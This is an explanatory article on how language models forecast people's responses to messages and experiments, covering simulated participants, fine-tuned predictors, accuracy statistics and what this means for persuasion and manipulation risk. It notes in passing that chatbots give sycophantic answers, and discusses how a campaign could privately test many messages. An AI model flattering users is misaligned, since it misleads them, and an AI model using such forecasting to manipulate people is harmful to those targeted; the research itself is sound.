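# Language models that predict how people respond to interventions, and what this means for persuasion risk

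## What it means to predict a response to an intervention

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2022 social scientists have also used them to forecast how people will respond when somebody shows them a message, offers a payment or changes a rule. These forecasts can be good. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that predictions from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, correlated strongly with the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. A health agency could use such forecasts to pick a better vaccination leaflet before printing it, but a propagandist could use them too, which is why people who study the risks of AI have taken an interest in this research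 method.

### Experiments and average effects

An intervention, or treatment, is whatever researchers do to one group of people in an experiment and not to another. In the typical trial that Miller (2025) describes in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, researchers have some participants read a text, watch a short video or play a game about a topic such as vaccines. They then ask for opinions on the topic and compare the answers with those of a control group, which didn't get the text, video or game. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that, luck aside, the groups differ only in what the researchers did to them. People who choose for themselves to read about vaccines differ in many other ways from people who don't.

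The usual summary of the result is the average treatment effect, or ATE:

ATE = mean(Y | treated) − mean(Y | control)

Here Y is the outcome, and the vertical bar means "among people in this group". Suppose 2,000 adults take part in a trial. Half read a short message about influenza, and then all 2,000 say whether they intend to get a flu jab. If 46% of the readers say yes, compared with 42% of the control group, the average treatment effect is 46 − 42 = 4 percentage points.

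With a thousand people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about two points, so the true effect behind that 4-point difference might well be 2 or 6. A forecast can therefore miss the trial's result even if it gets the true effect right. The 4 points are also a net figure, so we can't tell from them whether, per thousand people, the message won over 40 and put nobody off, or won over 140 and put off 100.

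In a survey experiment, participants read something in a questionnaire and then answer questions about it, often minutes later. A field experiment takes place in an ordinary setting and usually records what people do, such as whether patients who got a text reminder turn up at the clinic. Field experiments are harder to simulate. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier automated frameworks could handle only laboratory experiments in which people answer surveys or rating scales.

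A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome, so that researchers can compare them directly. The International Climate Psychology Collaboration, for example, tested 11 interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. It measured two attitudes, belief in climate change and support for climate policy, and one behaviour, pro-environmental action. Attitudes and behaviour were only weakly related. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 in the human data between a person's belief and that person's action, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across interventions, the correlation between the effect on belief and the effect on action was −0.03, so the interventions that increased belief most did not tend to increase action more than the others did. A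 forecaster who can predict which message will change people's beliefs about the climate may therefore be unable to predict which one will change their behaviour.

### The first simulated participants

In early work, researchers prompted language models to answer as a described person would. For *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of short first-person backstories built from real respondents' answers to American surveys, and recorded how likely it was to complete a sentence about the respondent's vote with each candidate's name. This "silicon sample" put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in the 2016 presidential election at 43.2%, against 47.7% among the real respondents. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), tested several models on four classic experiments, including Stanley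 Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believe that they are giving a stranger electric shocks. The more recent models reproduced the human findings in three of the four. The exception was the "wisdom of crowds", where many people guess at a quantity and their guesses scatter around the truth. With some newer models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even to questions as obscure as the melting point of aluminium. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory, which researchers could study by giving it a budget, information and preferences and observing how it behaves in a given situation. In the 2026 version of that work, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning asked GPT-4 to judge whether a shop may raise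 the price of snow shovels after a storm. It rated bigger increases as less fair, and its judgments were harsher when it was prompted to be a socialist than when it was prompted to be a libertarian. Horton and colleagues still recommend confirming such results with people, and using simulation chiefly as a cheap pilot.

### Answers, effects and individual reactions

*Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* notes that interest has since widened from simulating opinions to simulating the effects of experiments. The two are easy to confuse, since the same simulated participants can supply both. A forecast about people can predict an answer, an effect or a reaction. For the flu message, a predicted answer might be that 42% of people who haven't read it will say yes. A predicted effect might be that the message will raise that figure by 4 points. A predicted reaction might be that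 it will change one particular woman's mind but not her brother's.

A model can predict each group's answers fairly accurately and still get the effect wrong. Suppose the true figures are 42% for the control group and 46% for the readers, and a model predicts 43% for both. Its errors of 1 and 3 points would be respectable for an opinion poll, but it predicts no effect when the true effect is 4 points. A model that predicts 60% and 64% would be hopeless as a poll, but it gets the effect exactly right because both figures are 18 points too high and the errors cancel when we subtract one from the other.

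Most text about people records which things occur together, which leaves open what would happen if someone intervened. If people who have seen a pro-vaccine leaflet are more willing to get vaccinated, the leaflet may have convinced them, or clinics may hand leaflets to people who have already come for the jab. A model could capture this association perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of posting the leaflet to every household. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that, without causal assumptions, even complete knowledge of how characteristics and answers are distributed in a population does not determine the results of an intervention. It adds that a model that gets that distribution wrong can't guarantee correct predictions about interventions either, so the model that predicted 60% and 64% was right about the effect, but this gives no grounds to trust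 its next prediction.

By this argument, a model isn't guaranteed to predict responses to an intervention correctly, but it could still do so if it has picked up causal knowledge somewhere else. Horton and colleagues point out that the training text includes much, perhaps all, of published social science, and therefore the reported results of a great many experiments, so a model may well have picked up causal knowledge there. We would have to test a model to find out whether that is enough to predict responses to a new intervention.

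In a real experiment, random assignment keeps everything except the treatment equal. In a simulated one, a researcher changes a few words of the prompt, and the model may then fill in the rest of the scene differently. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this for the prices of 40 products. A higher price in the prompt can suggest, for example, a more upscale shop or a time when everything costs more, so the simulated customer responds to those changes as well as to the price. Each answer can look human even though the difference between the answers doesn't isolate the effect of the treatment. Gui and Toubia got better predictions from every model they tested when the prompt revealed the experiment's design, which researchers normally hide from human participants.

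Recent evidence suggests that a model can predict the effects of experiments well and still predict survey answers poorly. Aher and colleagues expected surveys to be easier to simulate, because so much internet text links political opinions to age, race or party, whereas what people do sometimes contradicts what they answer. But Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) likewise reports that samples from GPT 5.4 diverge meaningfully from human ones. Yet GPT-4, an older model, predicted the effects of experiments well. These studies differ too much in their models, questions and methods for a strict comparison, but Li and Ji measured both abilities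 on the same simulated responses and found only a weak relation between them.

Predicting how each individual will react is harder still. The message that won over 40 people per thousand and the one that won over 140 and put off 100 both had a 4-point effect, so even an exact forecast of that effect cannot show who would change their minds, or how many. Predictions about individuals are also hard to check, because each person in the flu trial either read the message or did not, and no one can observe the same person both ways at the same time. Asking people before and after helps a little, though some would have changed their minds anyway. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin as a model prompted with one person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other information to answer as that person would. Researchers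 can compare the twin's answers with the person's own, but they cannot check its prediction of a message's effect on that person, because they never observe that effect.

Argyle and colleagues wrote that their silicon samples did not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. In their 2020 voting data, GPT-3's predicted vote matched the respondent's own for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of pure independents, which is barely better than chance. Independents are the voters a campaign would most like to predict, since it has little need of a model to tell it how strong partisans will vote.

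### Right ranking, right size

A forecast of effects can be right about which intervention works best and wrong about how well any of them works. Researchers use two measures to keep these apart. The correlation between predicted and measured effects runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the interventions with larger predicted effects also had larger measured ones. Multiplying every prediction by two leaves it unchanged. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, captures size:

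RMSE = √ mean((predicted effect − measured effect)²)

Root-mean-square error is the typical size of the prediction errors, in the units of the outcome, with large errors counting more than small ones. In the invented example below, two forecasters predict the effects of four messages in percentage points.

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
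| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Forecaster 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Forecaster 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.95 | 1.5 |

Although Forecaster 2 has the smaller error, it would send out the worst of the four messages. Forecaster 1 would choose the best message but tell the client to expect twice its real effect. Halving Forecaster 1's estimates would correct them, but only someone with measurements from real people would know to do that. GPT-4's performance on the 70 experiments looked more like Forecaster 1's. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments, but its estimates were around twice as large as the real effects.

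Which error matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing which of four messages to send needs to know how their effects rank, but someone judging whether a campaign is worth its cost, or whether a hostile one could swing an election, needs to know how large the effect is.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the power to steer

Persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, such as panic or loneliness. Stating the true risk of influenza in a leaflet is persuasion, and inventing a death in the next street is manipulation. There is no agreed test for the cases in between. For example, a leaflet might give a true account of one death, which the sender chose because it frightens readers more than the statistics would. If manipulation requires deception, this isn't manipulation, because readers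 can check every word. If it is enough that the leaflet works through a fear out of proportion to the danger, then it probably is. The sender could reply that people underrate influenza and that a vivid story brings their fear closer to what the facts warrant. A definition that counted every appeal to emotion as manipulation would include most public health campaigns.

A lie and a good argument that each gain four points have the same average treatment effect, so a model that forecasts effects well can help people who use either. Writing about GPT-3 in 2022, Argyle and colleagues warned that people could combine such models with other advances to target groups for misinformation, manipulation and fraud.

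The ability to forecast reactions helps an AI system, or the person using it, steer people only if they can choose what to send. Someone who can forecast the effects of four messages can send the strongest. In the example above, the strongest message beats the average of the four by 1.5 points, which is the most that even a perfect forecaster could gain by choosing one of them to send to everyone. To gain more, someone has to write stronger messages or match each message to the people it will move. Those people then have to notice the message and act on it in ordinary life, where no researcher has asked them to read it to the end.

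## How a language model is made to forecast an experiment

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer predicted the results of their 70 experiments by, in effect, rerunning each one with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They needed only the texts that participants read, the questions they answered afterwards and the answer scales. The forecasts use no measured results, so researchers can apply the same procedure to an experiment that nobody has run.

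### From a questionnaire to a predicted effect

The researcher starts by collecting the exact wording of the materials. For example, the earlier influenza message could be paired with a new question, "How likely are you to get a flu jab this winter?", answered on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). The researcher includes these labels in the prompt with the question because an answer of 70 would be ambiguous without them.

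Next, the researcher needs people to simulate. Ashokkumar and colleagues drew demographic profiles from a representative sample of Americans. One profile might describe a 67-year-old woman with a college degree who votes Republican. Drawing whole profiles from a real sample keeps the combinations of traits realistic. Picking age, education and party separately would produce too many unlikely combinations, such as 19-year-olds with doctorates.

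Each profile then gets one prompt per condition. The treatment prompt describes the person, gives the flu message and asks the question, and the control prompt leaves out the message. A language model calculates a probability for every possible continuation of a text, so the researcher can have it produce a single answer or average over the probabilities. If the answer 50 has a probability of 30%, 60 has 50% and 70 has 20%, the average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 59. Some developers don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers who use their models have to collect many single answers and average those.

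Unlike a real person, a profile can answer under both conditions, so the two simulated groups are identical and random differences between them can't distort the estimated effect. Any bias in the model remains. If GPT-4 overestimates how much a vivid fact moves people, using ten thousand profiles instead of a hundred will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the answers, so Ashokkumar and colleagues varied the wording and averaged the results. With three wordings, the invented flu forecast might look like this:

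| Prompt wording | Mean answer with message | Mean answer without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are taking part in a survey" | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| "Answer as this person would" | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| "Predict this person's answer" | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Average | 62 | 54 | 8 |

The predicted average treatment effect is 62 − 54 = 8 points. This is a raw prediction, because nobody has yet corrected it against results from real people. GPT-4 tends to overestimate effects about twofold, so 4 points would be a better guess.

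The profiles are meant to make the simulated sample resemble the population, but they also introduce error. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. This exaggeration doesn't bias the predicted effect if it's the same with and without the message. If it differs, the errors can still cancel out in the average across groups. For example, if the message moves Democrats and Republicans by 4 points each, and the model predicts +10 for Democrats and −2 for Republicans, the average over two equally large groups is still 4. But an agency that used the forecast to choose whom to send the message to would leave out Republicans, who are half the people it could have persuaded.

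### Asking for the result directly

A researcher can also ask the model directly what an experiment will find, instead of simulating the participants. Chen, Hu and Lu did this for 276 published economics experiments in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extract each experiment's set-up and conclusions from the published paper and write two false versions of every conclusion. If a paper concluded that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase it and that there is no relationship. An OpenAI GPT model then read the set-up and the three statements, in shuffled order, and chose one. Chen and colleagues repeated each prompt several times because the model's choice could vary between runs.

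Chen and colleagues used models from two companies so that the model making the predictions hadn't also processed the papers. They checked the extracted material by hand, threw out 377 conclusions that made no sense or weren't in the papers, and kept 1,261.

They tested only the direction of each effect. They removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income". A campaigner could use such a forecast to learn that two messages would both help, but not to choose the one that would help more.

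Direct forecasts can include effect sizes, though. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the effects that the experiment found, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87), while GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07. Because this is one experiment, the small difference between GPT-4 and the experts could easily have been reversed, but the gap between the two models is too large to dismiss as chance.

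Asking the model directly for a forecast requires one answer, while simulating a thousand profiles under two conditions and three wordings requires 6,000. Direct forecasting also suits field experiments, whose outcomes, such as a family's income two years later, don't fit naturally into a questionnaire. And the model can draw on what researchers have written about similar trials, for example that reminders usually have small effects, which a simulated 67-year-old would have no reason to know.

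Simulation can bring out things that a language model gets wrong when asked directly. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton had language models act out scenes such as a negotiation, a bail hearing and an auction. The prices in the simulated auctions closely followed auction theory, but the model was inaccurate when asked to predict those prices directly. Its predictions improved greatly once the researchers gave it a causal model, a set of equations for what affects what, fitted to the simulated results. The model was predicting the behaviour of other simulated participants, so simulation may have no such advantage for predicting real people.

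Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a method in between. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to random groups of users. Spotify's team took thousands of such tests of news headlines and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, what share of typical users would click on each version. The difference between the two predicted shares recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. GPT-4o mini therefore underestimated effects, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues' forecaster overestimated them. The two projects used different models, outcomes and prompts, and we can't tell which of these made the difference. Halving every prediction would have improved Ashokkumar and colleagues' forecasts but made Spotify's worse.

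More recent simulations give the model a task instead of a questionnaire. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) describes projects in which AI agents, models that can take actions as well as produce text, play the users in a controlled experiment. This could help forecast what people do, although in early validation studies the agents matched people in aggregate but differed systematically from them as individuals.

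For a forecast, it hardly matters which method produces more lifelike simulated people. The computer scientist Ben Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents, but he sees nothing wrong with using a model for prediction (*Frontiers in Making up People*, 2026). Nobody has to talk to voters to forecast an election. A poll meant to measure what people think now is different, because a measurement has to be connected to what it measures. By this reasoning, we can treat the simulated participants in a forecast as steps in a calculation and judge the calculation by how accurate the forecast is.

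### What averaging over prompts can't fix

Repeating one prompt many times evens out the randomness in the model's answers, and varying the wording also evens out the effect of any single phrasing. Researchers can remove the randomness by having the model always give its most probable answer, but the forecast then still depends on the one phrasing they chose.

Neither precaution helps with an error that all the phrasings share. As with the prices that Gui and Toubia studied, a flu message in the prompt may also suggest, for example, a bad outbreak this winter, and twenty rewordings would probably all suggest it too. The remedy is again to reveal the experiment's design in the prompt. Real participants don't get this information, but they don't need it, because a researcher who hands out leaflets at random doesn't cause an outbreak. Gui and Toubia also found that such unambiguous prompts are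 still useful after fine-tuning, because they keep a model's predictions stable even when its training includes irrelevant data.

### Training a model on people's answers

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Developers train chatbots to be helpful rather than to answer like the public. Miller describes weaknesses including answers that vary too little and sycophantic answers, which tell users what they seem to want to hear. Fine-tuning on people's real answers trains the model to match those answers instead.

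Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled a dataset called SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They turned each response into an exercise. The prompt contains the participant's demographic details, the condition and the question, and the solution is the answer that this participant actually gave. During training, the model pays a penalty for each exercise:

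penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual answer)

If the model gave a person's actual answer a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave that answer 50%, the loss is 0.7. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss. Suppose 30% of the people who fit a certain prompt answer "4". The total is lowest when the model gives "4" a probability of 30%, so training moves the model's probabilities toward the shares of people who give each answer.

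Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They called the resulting models Socrates. The strongest started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to shift the predicted answers along the scale, on average, to match the spread of the real ones. The other was accuracy on each participant's own answer. The results on the 40 unseen experiments were:

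| | Distance from real answers (lower is better) | Accuracy on individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing all answers equally often | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on pairs of answers | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Best achievable, estimated from human data | 0.125 | |

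The paper's preprint reports an improvement of 26% over the original Qwen model and 13% over GPT-4o, while the final version, in the proceedings of the EMNLP conference in November 2025, reports 36% and 15%. Both pairs of figures fit the same scores. The distance fell from 0.205 for the original Qwen model to 0.151, which is a drop of 26% relative to 0.205 or 36% relative to 0.151. GPT-4o's distance of 0.174 gives 13% or 15% in the same way. The higher figures therefore need not mean that the model got better between versions, and 26% is closer to what most readers would understand by an improvement.

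Before fine-tuning, Qwen matched the spread of real answers no better than guessing would. Fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap between that and the best achievable score, but accuracy on individuals fell. This can happen because matching the spread and predicting individuals reward different predictions. Suppose a quarter of people answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by half a point on average. A model that spreads its predictions exactly as people spread their answers is wrong by three-quarters of a point, because it sometimes predicts 3 for someone who says 5. To raise individual accuracy, Kolluri and colleagues instead trained Qwen on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer one to the other in a way that brought out differences between demographic groups. Individual accuracy rose slightly, but most of the gain in matching the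 spread disappeared.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested whether a model fine-tuned on some conditions of an experiment could predict others. Fine-tuning reduced the distance for LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, by 71% on unseen conditions and by 49% on unseen questions within the same experiments. They suggest that language models may already be able to predict how a treatment changes people's answers, but not what people would answer without it. That would fit GPT-4's results, which were good for treatment effects and poor for surveys. But the model may have done well on unseen conditions because it had already trained on real answers to the same questions from the experiment's other groups. Most messages move people by only a few points, so a model that repeated those answers and predicted no effect would also get very close.

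The same doubt applies to the main result. Kolluri and colleagues measured statistical realism (how closely simulated answers resemble real ones), not the accuracy of predicted effects. Someone choosing between messages would need to see how well predicted effects correlate with measured effects before and after fine-tuning.

General models are also easier to use, since the user needs no training data. Chen and colleagues avoided fine-tuning partly because other researchers often can't access the fine-tuned model to repeat the work. Kolluri and colleagues addressed this by releasing their data, code and models. However, their data covers only Americans answering closed questions. The general model they beat, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so it is unclear whether a small fine-tuned model would still beat the best general models of late 2026.

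### Centaur

Centaur, a model of this kind published in *Nature* in 2025, is one of Meta's larger Llama models, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each experiment is rewritten as text. In one common type, a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The transcript lists each choice and its payout, and the model has to predict the next choice.

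Psych-101 has about 178 choices per person, compared with about seven responses per person in SocSci210. Centaur can therefore base its predictions on much of a participant's earlier behavior, whereas the Socrates models have little information beyond demographics. But the tasks in Psych-101 are mostly about gambling, learning and memory, so Centaur's success at them is only indirect evidence that it can predict how people respond to a political message.

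Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. A cognitive model is a set of equations whose parts have a psychological meaning, such as how quickly a person learns from a loss. Centaur also still worked when its developers changed a task's story or structure. They took this as progress towards a single model of human cognition, since a model that had only summarized its training data should have failed on the altered tasks.

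Others think a model can predict choices without modelling what produces them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes this argument in general terms, and it applies to Centaur. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100. They may dislike any risk, feel losses more strongly than gains, or simply have looked at the £100 first. A model that predicts the refusal could have learned any of these processes, or only that people usually refuse such bets. To tell which, a researcher would have to change something that matters under one explanation but not the others, for example by describing the same outcomes as two gains of different sizes. Wang argues that anyone who claims a model explains decisions should say which process it has captured, and then rule out the possibility that it only predicts well and produces a plausible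 explanation afterwards.

A further reason for doubt in Centaur's case is that it doesn't have to forget anything, because the transcript is in its prompt. People do forget, and this affects what they choose. Centaur could still learn to predict their choices. A defender could reply that a good psychologist reading the same transcript wouldn't have to forget either, and that a model doesn't need to share every mechanism with what it models. I think this reply is fair if Centaur is only meant to predict choices, but weak if it is meant to explain how people make them.

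 The claim that Centaur models cognition needs the explanation.

The distinction matters for forecasting too, because a model that has captured the process behind people's choices should better predict how they respond to an intervention unlike any in its training data. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026) leaves open whether fine-tuning on human choices produces real strategic understanding or only surface resemblance. In its tests of twelve language models on more than 2,400 simple two-player games, larger models generally matched people's choices more closely, but this again measures fit and doesn't show whether the models captured the process behind those choices.

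### Why training on text could be enough

GPT-4 was trained to predict how texts continue, not to forecast experiments. But people wrote most of those texts, so predicting them well requires some knowledge of people. A letter about a fuel tax is likely to continue differently if a farmer wrote it than if a student did. Online arguments contain a claim, a reply and sometimes a change of mind. Picking up such patterns reduces a model's errors in training, so training reinforces them without anyone specifying them. The training text also includes published experiments, which may help the model forecast new ones.

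This helps explain the ability, but it doesn't tell us which of these sources a given forecast depends on. Recall of published results can't fully explain the forecasts, because Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the correlations stayed high for studies that were not published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data. But an unpublished study may still closely resemble older ones. For instance, there are decades of research on vaccination campaigns, so a model could predict the effect of a new flu message well by analogy, without understanding how a reader would react.

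If the forecasts rely mainly on analogy with earlier research, they should be less accurate for kinds of intervention that social scientists have never studied, even ones people often write about. They should instead be less accurate where people seldom write down their reactions, even if researchers have run many experiments, if they rely mainly on everyday text. It is hard to tell which is true from survey experiments on familiar American topics, because both researchers and the public have written about those topics at length.

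## Scoring forecasts against real experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with 469 measured effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States, which had 119,330 participants. They needed many experiments with trustworthy results, preferably ones that GPT-4 couldn't have read about. All the samples were nationally representative, and the original researchers had preregistered the experiments, meaning that they had recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. This makes the archive a fairer test than a collection of journal articles, because researchers and journals tend to favour results in which something worked. A forecaster who always predicted success would do well on published findings without knowing much about people.

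### How strong the correlation is

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. This preprint of the paper that later appeared in *Nature* is based on a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, so its figures may differ a little from the final ones.

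No forecaster could have reached 1. Each measured effect is the true effect plus sampling noise, and nobody can predict the noise. The adjusted correlation estimates how well the predictions match the true effects:

adjusted r = raw r ÷ √(share of the variation in measured effects that is real)

The preprint's adjusted figure is 0.91, which implies that about 87% of the variation in measured effects was real, since 0.85 ÷ √0.87 ≈ 0.91. A forecaster who knew every true effect would have had a raw correlation of √0.87, or about 0.93, so GPT-4's 0.85 was not far below the maximum. The raw figure is more useful for judging how well forecasts will match the next trial's measurements, because that trial will have noise too. The adjusted figure is more useful to someone who cares about the true effect, such as an agency about to post a leaflet to millions of homes.

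The share of variation that a set of predictions accounts for is the square of the correlation, which for GPT-4 is 83% for the true effects (0.91²) and 72% for the measured ones (0.85²). These percentages assume the predictions have first been put on the right scale, and GPT-4's raw predictions were much too large. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of simulating people with language models, gives the adjusted correlation as the share of variation when it states that GPT-4 "predicted 91% of the variation" in treatment effects.

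The 469 effects are also weaker evidence than 469 independent effects would be. They come from 70 experiments, almost seven from each, and effects from one experiment tend to share a topic and a control group. A model that misjudges how Americans feel about the topic could get all seven wrong together. The real sample size is therefore closer to 70 than to 469 when judging how much of the result might be luck. That is still far more than the one experiment Lippert and colleagues used.

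### People's forecasts of the same results

Hewitt and colleagues also asked lay people to forecast the results. In the preprint, their pooled forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.79, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4. Averaging many people's guesses cancels much of the individual error, so a typical person would have scored below 0.79. The preprint describes GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. The *Nature* paper describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which is the safer interpretation because the gap is so small.

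GPT-4 and the crowd were better together. The average of their forecasts correlated at 0.88 in the preprint, and Bickley notes that the published study likewise found the combination more accurate than either source alone. If two sets of forecasts have the same spread, the correlation of their average with the results is

r(average) = (r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2 × (1 + ρ))

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate correlations with the results and ρ is their correlation with each other. Putting in 0.85, 0.79 and 0.88 gives a ρ of about 0.74. Because both sets track the same results, they would correlate at about 0.67 (0.85 × 0.79) even if their errors had nothing in common. The errors therefore overlapped only slightly, and averaging cancelled many of them. If GPT-4 had merely reproduced the conventional wisdom of the crowd, averaging the two would have gained nothing.

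Lippert and colleagues found a similar benefit when people used the model themselves. In their second study, participants from a university subject pool forecast more accurately when they could ask a GPT-4 chatbot questions.

On this evidence, a model offers a persuasion campaign forecasts that are cheaper, faster and more private than a crowd's, but not much more accurate. A campaign could already get forecasts about as good as GPT-4's by paying a crowd of ordinary people to guess. However, it would have to pay them again for each new batch of messages and show them material it might prefer to keep quiet. With a model, it can test thousands of messages in an afternoon without anyone outside the campaign seeing them.

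### Could GPT-4 have remembered the results?

GPT-4's training data might have included some of the 70 results, so Ashokkumar and colleagues also scored it on just the studies that had not been published or publicly posted when that data ended. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.90 for these studies, compared with 0.85 for the whole archive.

A correlation depends partly on how widely the effects vary. The correlation for the unpublished experiments could be 0.90 because they included more large effects in both directions, rather than because GPT-4 is better at forecasting results it has never seen.

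The test rules out the possibility that GPT-4 was repeating results it had read, but it is weaker against the possibility that GPT-4 had read what researchers expected. A preregistration can become public long before the results do, and it normally states the expected direction of the effect. Earlier papers by the same researchers would contain similar hints. A forecast that relied on such hints would still be a real forecast, since the result was not in the training data. But it would depend on the judgment of experts who had already thought about that particular intervention, and a campaigner with a new kind of message couldn't count on anyone having done so.

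Researchers can't simply repeat the test on the same archive with the latest model, because a model trained after the results became public may have learned them. A clean test needs experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, so almost every new generation of models requires new experiments.

### Ranking messages that all push the same way

A forecaster can achieve a high correlation by predicting only obvious differences, such as that an argument for flu vaccination will raise uptake more than an argument against it. Suppose two messages in favour of the vaccine raise willingness to have it by 4 and 6 points, and two reports about side effects lower it by 4 and 6. Forecasts based only on which side each text takes might be +5, +5, −5 and −5. These forecasts correlate with the real effects at 0.98, but they don't help an agency choose between the two favourable messages.

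Megastudies remove most of this easy credit because their interventions usually have the same aim. Ashokkumar and colleagues built a second archive, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlations were lower. The preprint, which covered nine megastudies with 346 effects, gives correlations of 0.47 for the survey megastudies and 0.27 for the field megastudies.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a forecast equals the true effect plus an unrelated error, then

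r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects and e is the spread of the errors. Take a forecaster whose errors have a spread of 4 points. In an archive where the true effects have a spread of 10 points, the correlation is 0.93. In a megastudy where they have a spread of 2, the same forecaster with the same errors gets 0.45. Sampling noise also does more damage when the true effects are close together. If noise adds a spread of 2 points to true effects with a spread of 2, even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured effects is only 0.71.

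So a lower correlation in megastudies need not mean that GPT-4 understands their topics less well. But the lower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between messages. A correlation r is easier to interpret as the chance that the forecaster would put a random pair of interventions in the right order. If forecasts and measured effects both follow bell curves, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

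| Experiments in the 2024 preprint | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 70 survey experiments | 0.85 | 82% |
| Survey megastudies | 0.47 | 66% |
| Field megastudies | 0.27 | 59% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A 9-point improvement on that in the field could still be worth using if the forecast costs almost nothing, but it is too small to base a whole campaign on a single such choice.

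Experts also find these comparisons hard. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the megastudy results about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. The field figure may also be lower because field experiments usually measure behaviour, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* reports that models appear to predict behaviour by extrapolating from attitudes.

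### Effects that come out too large

In the preprint, multiplying every prediction by 0.56 corrected GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects. In the earlier flu example, the raw prediction of 8 points becomes 8 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 points.

This correction cut the root-mean-square error from 10.9 points to 5.3. The mean squared error fell from 119 to 28, so about three-quarters of it was due to the scale alone.

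An error of 5.3 points is still large next to a forecast of 4.5. If errors of that typical size followed a bell curve around the forecast, the trial would have about a one-in-five chance of measuring no gain or a loss. The true chance is probably lower for a modest message, because a root-mean-square error gives extra weight to the biggest misses, which probably came from experiments with big effects. Part of the 5.3 points is also noise in the trials. Even so, a rescaled forecast gives only a plausible range for an effect, so a health agency that needs to know whether its leaflet gains 2 points or 6 still has to run the trial.

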